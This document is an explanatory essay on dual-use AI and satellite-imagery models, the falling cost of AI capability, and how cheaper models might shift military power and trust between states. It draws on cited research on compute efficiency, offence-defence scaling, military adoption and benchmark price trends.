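# Dual-use digital technology, cheap military capability and distrust between states

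## What dual-use digital technology is and why its cost matters

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Rockets and nuclear reactors are familiar examples, and most digital technology is dual-use too. Computers that run a climate model can also run simulations for military planning, as Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma*. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a wider range of dual uses than most technologies, because a single AI model can do many kinds of civilian and military work.

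If a cheap civilian product can do military work, small states and armed groups may become able to hurt much stronger opponents, quickly and for little money. Because the same technology can serve civilian and military purposes, a government also cannot easily tell what a rival's AI is for, and may assume the worst.

The term "dual-use" has two senses. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction and also had peaceful purposes. In arms control and export control, it still means technology with civilian and military uses. In wider debates about science and society, it often covers anything built for a good purpose that others could use to do harm, including non-military harm such as a fraudster's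 use of a chatbot. European Union law follows the civil-military sense and expressly includes software. According to the legal database EUR-Lex, an exporter who wants a licence must tell the authorities who will use the item and what for. This is sensible because the authorities often cannot judge an export from the item alone.

Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception*, but technologies vary in how much their military and civilian versions differ. A battleship differs from a cargo vessel in size, shape and building material, and disguising a warship as a merchant ship makes it perform worse. Many military drones, on the other hand, look just like civilian ones. A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It may have no separate military version at all, since a language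 model that answers customers' complaints can also sort intelligence reports.

Methods and software, as well as finished products, move between civilian and military use. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) gives the example of a flood-mapping system that could later support border surveillance. Righetti and Boulanin note that Ukrainian drone makers now widely use Betaflight, free flight-control software for small multi-rotor aircraft, in their kamikaze drones.

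The main source of funding has also changed. Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company, at times drew up to 95 percent of its revenue from the US military or NASA, Hickey notes. By contrast, Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, writes that commercial industry pays for most AI development and has civilian uses in mind. Cost matters because civilian customers have already paid for the expensive development, so an army, rich or poor, may have to pay only to adapt the technology.

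### How developers make a model and others adapt it

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The first and most computationally intensive round, pre-training, gives the model its general abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips and computing time are usually called "compute".

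Running a finished model, known as inference, also takes compute, but the cost grows with use and doesn't require a large sum at the start. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular task through a short further round of training on a small, specialised set of examples. Its upfront cost falls between those of initial training and inference. Most of the expense therefore comes before anyone has fixed the model's purpose, and changing that purpose afterwards is comparatively cheap.

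Somebody who never paid for pre-training can still benefit from it, for example by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Specialists avoid calling such models "open source" because the developer usually keeps the training data and methods private. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot undo the release, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses. Users can also remove safeguards more easily than with a closed model, and the developer cannot monitor what they do with it.

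Another way is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It requires only those outputs, so it works even when the stronger model's weights are secret. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, it helps developers who are behind catch up with the frontier, the most capable AI models at a given time, but cannot by itself move the frontier forward.

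### From mapping crops to finding vehicles

Satellite images are a good example of dual use because their civilian and military uses are both ordinary and well documented. *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models* (Cazares, 2026) explains how the usual kind of model for analysing them is made. The developer hides patches of satellite images and trains the model to fill them in from what remains visible, which requires no labelled images. The model has two parts, a large "backbone" that condenses an image into a general description and a small "head" that turns the description into an answer. After this pre-training, the developer discards the patch-filling head and keeps the backbone. A user then attaches a new head and fine-tunes it on a small set of labelled images.

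Farming is a standard use of models trained on satellite images. The research institute Ai2 pre-trained OlmoEarth, a family of open models, on roughly ten terabytes of satellite data. Governments and charities are adapting these models for food security and for monitoring deforestation, according to Ai2's *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026). For *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications* (2026), researchers downloaded three publicly released models, fine-tuned them on images labelled with official US crop maps, and tested them on a region not used in training.

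To find vehicles instead of crops, an engineer replaces the crop-mapping head with one that draws boxes around objects, then fine-tunes it on pictures in which someone has marked the vehicles. The backbone stays the same. Cazares moves between such tasks without comment, from telling "annual crops" apart from buildings to tracing the outlines of airplanes on a tarmac. Some newer models, pre-trained on images paired with captions, do not need the fine-tuning. The user types "building", then "golf course", and the same model looks for each.

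The images are a bigger obstacle than the model. The crop researchers used images from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose sharpest images have pixels ten metres across. *Soft-labeling Strategies for Rapid Sub-Typing* (2022) estimates that a saloon car covers roughly 100 pixels at 0.3 metres per pixel, which is about nine square metres, or less than a tenth of one Sentinel-2 pixel. *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (Van Etten, 2024) tested both kinds of image that the satellite company Planet sells. Cars could be detected reliably in the high-resolution images, whether parked or moving. Detection was far harder in the medium-resolution images, although moving vehicles left a coloured smear that made them detectable.

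Even with sharper satellite images, an army has to check that its detection software works on them. *Vehicle detection and counting from VHR satellite images* (2019) reports good results with images from the Pléiades satellites, but leaves open whether the same trained models would work on another satellite's images, even at the same resolution. The study predates today's foundation models, and some of their developers are trying to solve this problem. An army would still want to test a model on the new satellite's images before relying on it.

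Hickey says the costs of converting a civilian model to military use include military research, specialised hardware, testing and making the model compatible with existing defence systems. Elsewhere he adds training personnel. He also considers what outsiders can learn at each stage. The entries below roughly apply his reasoning to the vehicle detector, and those on images and staff are inferences from the example.

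| Part of the system | Reused or added | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights | Reused | Very little; the files are small and easy to move |
| Labelled pictures of vehicles | Added | Little, short of inspecting the data itself |
| Sharper, more frequent images | Added | The seller sees a purchase; others may see a satellite launch or drone flights |
| Compute for fine-tuning | Added, in small amounts | Little; only very large training runs have a conspicuous demand for power and cooling |
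| Testing | Added | Little; armed forces usually test in secret |
| Trained staff | Added | Some, through recruitment and exercises |
| Weapons | Added | Most; their type, trials and deployment all give clues |

The change of purpose happens during the steps that the table lists as cheap and hard to observe, so the software work may be finished long before a weapon appears. Cazares presents it as an advantage that the organisation that pre-trains the model never needs to see its users' labels or learn what they do with it, because this keeps sensitive missions confidential. But it also leaves the organisation unable to reassure anyone else about how the model is used. The OlmoEarth licence bars military use, according to the software company Voxel51, but it does not let Ai2 see what users do with the model on their own computers.

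### Cheap tools and competitive capability

A working vehicle detector is not enough to produce a military result. Competitive capability is the ability to achieve an effect that matters against a stronger opponent without matching that opponent overall. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that this lower standard is the one that counts, because a rival of the United States need not equal its spending on data centres if systems costing thousands of dollars can reliably destroy ones costing millions.

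The word "reliably" matters because a force needs more than the detector to fight. It needs pictures recent enough that the vehicle has not moved on, a way to send the position to a weapon in time, a weapon that can reach it, and people who can keep doing this while the enemy jams, hides and shoots back. Coercion also requires the opponent to believe that the damage will continue until it gives way. A cheaper model helps with one of these requirements. Whether it helps enough depends on which requirement the weaker side could not meet, and for a group with no suitable weapons, the obstacle is probably not the software.

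The second claim, about trust, rests on an older idea, the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. No authority stands above states to protect them, so each arms itself, and neighbours with imperfect information may mistake a defensive step for preparation to attack and arm in turn. Hickey uses the version that the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978, in which the danger grows when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell the two apart. Dual-use technology adds a more basic uncertainty about whether the technology is military at all.

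### What counts as weaponised AI

Governments and scholars do not agree on when an AI system becomes a weapon. Much US policy has relied on computing power as the measure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its main threshold for "dual-use foundation models" at 10^26 operations of training compute, and described such models as having at least tens of billions of parameters (the values, mostly weights, that are adjusted during training). Officials can count compute, license chips and inspect shipments, but they cannot measure or inspect intentions. The order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which suggests that its drafters did not think danger rises evenly with scale.

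Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponisation by intent and effect. Their definition covers the deliberate use of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to materially help with either. Because intent is difficult to prove, they also include any system with the immediate capability to do these things, whatever its maker intended. They object to compute thresholds because these miss small harmful systems and capture large harmless ones. The satellite models support the first objection. Of the eight that Cazares compares, the largest has 7 billion parameters and the others with a stated size have 600 million or fewer, so none comes near "tens of billions".

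Gupta and Reddie's own definition has trouble with the same example, though. They exclude a crop-monitoring model because it would need substantial retraining or redesign before it could identify military targets. That seems right for a program built from scratch to classify crops, but much less so for a foundation model that needs a new head and a small set of labelled pictures. Adapting that model looks closer to the "low-resource modifications" they mean to include. The definition is also very broad elsewhere, since it extends to intelligence analysis and logistics, where armies and companies want much the same software. A test of intent and effect tracks harm more closely than a test of compute, but it requires officials to judge how much work a conversion takes, and that amount is shrinking.

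### Four links that evidence can test

The two claims are easier to examine as four separate links. Any of them could fail while the others hold.

1. *Prices fall.* Researchers can measure this directly, by tracking what it costs to reach a fixed score on a fixed test and how long cheaper or open models take to get there. A test score says little about performance against an enemy, however. Bengio and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap" between results before release and usefulness in the real world.

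2. *Lower prices make weaker actors competitive.* Theory can specify when to expect this and when a stronger opponent would gain just as much. Controlled trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use, but they do so without an adversary. Observed cases of armed groups, criminals and states do have an adversary. They seldom allow anyone to separate the contribution of AI from that of money, foreign help or experience.

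3. *Intended use is hidden.* Technical analysis of the kind sketched for the vehicle detector bears on this, and so does the history of arms control, in which governments have had to decide whether they could tell a rival's military equipment from its civilian equipment. Vaynman and Volpe assembled a set of 24 technologies to study the question. Most of that record concerns physical objects, and software may be harder.

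4. *Hidden use causes distrust.* The evidence here is what governments say and do: strategy papers, export rules, military programmes, offers to talk. Officials often speak for effect, and rivals such as the United States and China had reasons for suspicion before either worried about AI. A government may also fear a rival's AI because it knows perfectly well that the use is military. To support this link, the record would have to show suspicion rising with uncertainty about use, and easing when that uncertainty is reduced.

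## Theories of who gains when a capability gets cheaper

A lower price helps every buyer, including the strongest. The same improvements that let a small state afford last year's AI capability let a large state afford a better one. Whether the weaker side gains ground therefore depends on how much advantage the better capability gives, whether armed forces can use what they buy, and how the opponent responds.

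### Access for followers, performance for leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of the cost of AI performance, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Here i is the developer's investment, f_h converts dollars into computing operations at a rate that depends on hardware prices, f_a represents the training algorithm, which converts those operations into performance, and p is the resulting performance. Both functions improve over time, because chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance.

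Rising compute efficiency has two effects. The *access effect* is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a fixed budget buys more performance each year, so every actor's capabilities improve. A large investor reaches a dangerous capability first, then a smaller company does, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large investor has something more capable, so dangerous capabilities can spread widely while the leader stays ahead. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others reach the same capability a "critical period", during which governments and leading developers can prepare defences.

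Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches $1 million after ln(100)/ln(r) years.

| Illustrative figures | Costs fall threefold a year | Costs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the capability costs $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| Time until it costs $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years |
| What $100 million buys when the capability costs $1 million | Training that would have cost $10 billion at the start | The same |

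When a follower can afford the capability with $1 million, a leader still spending $100 million can train with 100 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). The leader would have had the same advantage over a $1 million budget at the start. A faster fall in cost shortens the time that only the leader has the capability, but does not change the ratio between the two budgets.

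Real leaders also raise their spending. If this one doubled its budget every two years, the pace Pilz and colleagues give for large developers, it would spend about $430 million after 4.2 years, and its advantage would be 430-fold. Secrecy can also widen the gap. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023, so followers had to rediscover the improvements or hire people who knew them. But a follower that downloads an open-weight model, distils a closed one or steals its weights does not have to wait for training costs to fall.

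### What a hundredfold lead is worth

Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) argue that such leads will eventually matter little. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a formula that relates training compute C to a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, and the part above 1.7 falls slowly because the exponent is small. Multiplying compute by 100 multiplies that part by 100^(−0.155), or about 0.49. The leader in the illustrative example has therefore used 100 times as much compute as the follower to cut the reducible part of its loss roughly in half.

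Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer that spends $1,000 on training every year with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The leader pulls ahead at first, but extra spending achieves little as it nears the floor, while shared progress keeps moving the meek developer towards the same floor. With these figures, their formula puts the widest gap a little over three years after the start. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, moves it to about ten years, so the timing is less certain than the eventual narrowing of the gap.

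Followers who only want to run a model may catch up faster than those who train one. If the cost of running models falls tenfold, a user can run a model ten times larger on the same budget, and training a model of that size well takes about 100 times as much compute. The user gains this advantage only if somebody makes the larger model available.

The argument has a serious limitation, which Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which limits how much they can learn. Developers now also train models by trial and error and on data that other models generate. These methods may teach skills that the text does not contain. It is also unclear how a small difference in loss affects what a model can do.

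*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, largely answers that second point. It proves that the gap between leader and follower shrinks to zero on any measure with a ceiling, such as a percentage score, provided both keep improving exponentially and more compute never makes the score worse. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

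The gap between two models can shrink on one measure while growing on another. Suppose the follower's model makes a mistake on 2 percent of the steps in a task and the leader's on 1 percent, and that any mistake ruins the task. The follower's model has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps, and the leader's has the same chance with a task of about 69. If both later halve their error rates, to 1 percent and 0.5 percent, the gap in accuracy shrinks from one percentage point to half a point, but the gap in task length grows from 35 steps to 69. Anyone who needs a short task done reliably can now use the cheap model, while someone planning a long operation without human help has more reason than before to want the expensive one.

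### Thresholds of harm and contests with an opponent

Chess programs illustrate the difference between reaching a fixed standard and beating a rival. A budget smartphone can now defeat the human world champion, so anyone who only wants to do that gains nothing from a better program, but the phone still loses to a stronger program.

Some dangerous abilities resemble the match against the human, because most of the harm becomes possible once a model is good enough. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. It does not matter to the victims that a better model exists elsewhere. For these abilities the access effect is the important one, and the leader's advantage helps only if the leader can turn it into protection.

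The value of other abilities depends entirely on how they compare with an opponent's. Pilz and colleagues mention automated trading, in which a trader with a tiny speed advantage can take most of the profit. Air combat and electronic jamming probably work in a similar way. In such contests a leader can keep winning with a small margin, so the follower may keep losing even if capabilities converge as Gundlach and colleagues predict.

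Competitive capability combines the two. Once the vehicle detector from the previous section is good enough to find a truck, a better detector adds little. But the truck's owner can respond with camouflage, decoys or frequent movement, which raises the standard the detector has to meet. A cheap capability is most useful to a weak actor when the target cannot adapt quickly.

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that a government that restricts a rival's access to chips can preserve a lasting gap where further improvement always adds value, but can only delay the rival where meeting a fixed standard is enough. The delay may still be long, and the leader's advantage may grow during it before shrinking.

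### Attack and defence when both sides have more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both increase their investment in the same proportion. Cheaper technology has much the same effect as more investment, because each side can buy more drones or find more software flaws with the same money.

Their clearest example is the search for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system contains N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and repairs D, and if both search at random, the attacker can expect to have

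A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. The first part is what the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can expect to use |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search for flaws, they mostly find different ones at first, so more searching gives the attacker more to use. Later the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker's discoveries are of little use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion, in which a small defending army leaves gaps that an attacker can break through, while a large enough one covers the whole front.

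A leader can keep the constant advantage that Pilz and colleagues describe and still pass through the dangerous stage, becoming less safe for a while. Suppose there are ten flaws to find, and the defender always finds twice as many as the attacker. When the attacker finds one flaw, it can expect to have 0.8 usable flaws, meaning ones the defender has missed. That number rises to 1.25 when the attacker finds 2.5 flaws, and drops to zero only when the attacker finds five and the defender finds all ten.

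Missiles may never reach the stage that favours defence. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, an attack with 10 missiles produces one hit on average and an attack with 100 produces ten, even though the defender also fires ten times as many interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could put enough interceptors in the air to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. A defensive swarm of drones might manage it, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

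The result for software depends on whether defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if only the attacker invests, the attacker gains, which is a real possibility for organisations that are slow to adopt new defences. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small change in how fast defenders detect an intrusion, relative to how fast attackers get past each defence, can offset an enormous change in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow an attack down, for instance by requiring a person to approve large transfers. If both sides search for flaws with similar AI tools, they may find the same ones, which would favour the defender.

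Biology looks less favourable to defenders than software does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Writing and distributing a software patch can take days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a population takes far longer.

### Why armed forces may be slow to use what they can afford

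Military history suggests that an actor may be able to pay for a capability and still not have it, a possibility that all these models leave out. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies adoption-capacity theory to AI. In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on the unit price and on whether commercial companies already make the underlying technology. The organisational change is hardest when an innovation threatens what a force sees as its main job, or the standing of its most senior people.

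The aircraft carrier shows how much the second requirement can matter. The British navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and used the carrier's aircraft mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack on its own. The idea was hard to carry out even after everyone understood it, and the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed.

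Trade had already paid for railways, so dense networks spread across Europe and no state could keep a lead in them for long. The Prussian army still gained an advantage by being the first to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph to move large forces quickly.

Under this theory, armed forces should adopt some uses of AI faster than others. Software that tags objects in drone video fits into an existing job and threatens nobody's position, so it should spread quickly. Replacing crewed aircraft with swarms of cheap drones would threaten pilots, who run many air forces and may resist the change. Horowitz sees such resistance in the US military's failure to fund the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. He expects military AI to spread fast if it stays close to commercial products, and slowly if the most important uses come out of defence research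 or need more compute than most countries can buy. Slow adoption does not always protect strong militaries, because a newer force with fewer traditions to defend may reorganise first.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) stress the difficulty of the technology itself. They dispute the common view that rising states have an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that they can catch up cheaply by copying what others have invented. Imperial Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought before the First World War, but a century later China was struggling to build fighters to match America's, despite espionage and modern communications. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli explain that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. Engineers acquire it by practice and cannot fully write it down, so a spy cannot steal it in a file. Small faults also matter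 a great deal in a complex machine. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they note that an engine with a 0.1 percent chance of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), a review of their argument, observes that governments would not need export controls if technical difficulty were enough to stop the spread of weapons, and that states can buy advanced weapons instead of copying them. AI raises a further problem for the theory. An exact copy of a model's weights works as well as the original on suitable hardware, even if its new owner doesn't know how the developer made it. The owner needs tacit knowledge only to train the next model and to connect this one to sensors, radios and weapons. Complexity should therefore protect advanced aircraft and submarines from copying much better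 than it protects software. It offers little protection against an opponent that avoids complex machines, because a force that sends fifty disposable drones can tolerate failures that would be disastrous in a fighter.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding looks at whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the lasting advantage from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, goes to the country that spreads it through the most industries, which need not be the country that invented it. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers and technicians as well as a few brilliant researchers. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, makes the related point that broad access to AI does not guarantee that people will find applications for it. On this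 view, a poor state that downloads an excellent model may gain one useful weapon but very little general military strength. That weapon could still be enough for competitive capability, which requires only one effect that matters.

### Faster weapons research

AI may also change how quickly new weapons appear. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, which carry nuclear missiles and are useful as a deterrent because they are hard to find. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service life. For example, new superconductors could make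 sensors sensitive enough to detect a metal hull's magnetic effect and practical enough to deploy at sea.

This is a scenario, not a forecast, and it comes from OpenAI, which sells the kind of model that would do the research. But it includes possibilities that the theories about price leave out. A follower might catch up with today's weapons and find that they no longer work, or a discovery might make a stronger opponent's most expensive equipment obsolete. Pruet and colleagues think the outcome depends on how much compute such discoveries need. If they need vastly more than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China will make them, but if they need little, small groups could develop destabilising weapons.

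If capability rises gradually with compute, a state that is slightly behind its rival loses little by waiting. If capability could jump and make a small lead decisive, that state has a stronger reason to sabotage or attack first.

After a discovery, however, a navy must still manufacture the sensors, test them at sea, train crews and change its plans, and AI may speed up these steps much less than the research. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought that AI's military impact would depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. His view is close to Horowitz's, and it suggests that faster research would at first widen the gap between what researchers know and what armed forces use.

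### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What we should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access and performance effects (Pilz and colleagues) | Cheaper models reach each ability after a delay, while the best-funded developers stay ahead | Old abilities stay expensive, or followers who spend less overtake leaders |
| Meek models (Gundlach and colleagues) | The gap in loss and on fixed tests peaks and then shrinks, even as leaders spend more | The gap keeps growing long after the predicted peak |
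| Measures with and without ceilings (Fogelson and colleagues) | Followers close the gap in percentage scores but not in the length of task they can complete | Followers also close the gap in task length while leaders' compute keeps growing faster |
| Adoption capacity (Horowitz) | AI that fits existing jobs spreads fast, and AI that displaces senior roles appears first in newer forces | Large, established forces reorganise as quickly as new ones |
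| Complexity (Gilli and Gilli) | Weaker actors use simple weapons with good software and rarely match advanced aircraft or submarines | A follower quickly copies a complex weapon and makes it work |
| Skills (Ding) | Countries with the same models differ widely in how much they use them, in line with technical training | Access to models alone predicts how widely countries use them |
| Offensive-then-defensive scaling (Garfinkel and Dafoe) | Successful attacks rise at first, then fall where defenders can cover almost every weakness | Attacks keep succeeding after defenders reach that coverage |
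| Faster weapons research (Pruet and colleagues) | New weapons and sensors appear well ahead of military planning schedules | Scientific output rises, but new equipment arrives at the old pace |

Many of these predictions can be true together. A cheap model that matches last year's best is consistent with both Pilz and Gundlach, and only tracking the size of the remaining gap over several years can distinguish their predictions. An armed group that succeeds with cheap drones does not refute Gilli and Gilli, who expect complex weapons to be hard to copy and say much less about simple ones. The prediction about attack and defence is the hardest to test early, because successful attacks should rise whether attackers have a permanent advantage or a temporary one that defenders will later remove.

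## Measurements of falling cost and of followers' lag

If leaders keep advancing while each ability becomes affordable to others, the price of a given ability should fall quickly and followers should match leaders' earlier performance after a lag. Researchers have tracked both the price and the lag for several years, mostly for language models and mostly using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

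### The price of a fixed score

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Over the last three years, the price of a given score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. The article gives the same annual rate for the past five years, but its evidence for the earlier period, back to November 2021, is coarser.

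The article's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. (The article calls this model o3, but the model OpenAI released that month was the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or around 90-fold a year, which is far above the average.

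Prices fall fastest for scores near the best any model has achieved, and 75 percent was close to the best in January 2025. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a given score falls by 66 percent a quarter (75-fold a year) just after a model first reaches it, and by 32 percent a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new ability only until competitors offer it too.

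The MIT group behind the "meek models" argument arrived at a lower overall figure. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, counted the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that each model used on a benchmark. They multiplied these by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages, and then fitted this equation:

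log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

Here t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes at a fixed score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score on science questions and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. The estimate for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it used only 21 data points.

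These figures apply to models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Across all models, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two. In the MIT data, prices also fell fastest near the frontier. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

The two studies cover different periods and tests, so their estimates do not contradict each other. Roodman and Bye's rates run from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, published in 2025, ranged from 9- to 900-fold depending on the score. Gundlach and colleagues say the difference arises partly because the earlier work tracked the price of a token, whereas they tracked the price of completing the test. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use many more tokens. If a token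 costs half as much but the model uses ten times as many, the answer costs five times as much.

A falling price can reflect better technology, cheaper chips or smaller profit margins. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models, which any provider can host, so competition should keep prices close to cost. After they removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a fall of about threefold a year remained. They attribute it to algorithms, which they define broadly enough to include better training data and distillation.

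An army that runs a model on its own computers gains nothing when an AI company cuts its profit margin or sells at a loss. For such an army, the cost trend for open-weight models is a better guide than the headline price, and that cost is falling slightly more slowly.

### Costs at the frontier

Old abilities are getting cheaper, but the best models are becoming more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on running the models. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

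The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Cost has grown more slowly because the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by about 49 percent a year. If these rates continue for three years, a frontier training run will use 125 times as much compute as today and cost about 43 times as much.

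Total spending has grown even faster at some companies. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending includes experiments and serving customers as well as training.

The best-known example of cheap training is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU hours, where a GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. The training would take 57 days on a cluster of 2,048 chips, the size DeepSeek used.

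This figure covers only the official training of the finished model. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its experiments with designs, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips instead of renting them. A company that already knew the method might repeat the run for a few million dollars, but one that had to develop the method itself would spend much more.

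Training has become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a sixth of the 2.1 × 10^25 it estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 also scores higher on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks, so the compute needed just to match GPT-4 fell nearly threefold a year, or somewhat faster. Cheaper chips reduce the cost further.

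### How far behind the followers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that since January 2023 the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11). Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

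The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as level with an older leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher than the leader's, the lag is six months. The 8-point gap suggests a similar lag, because the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that pace it takes about seven months to rise 8 points.

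Models that fit on one gaming chip are further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. EXAONE 4.0, a model with 32 billion parameters from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent. Developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The lag for single-chip models is probably the most relevant measure for an armed group, which can buy such a chip in a shop and use the model without an account that a company could close.

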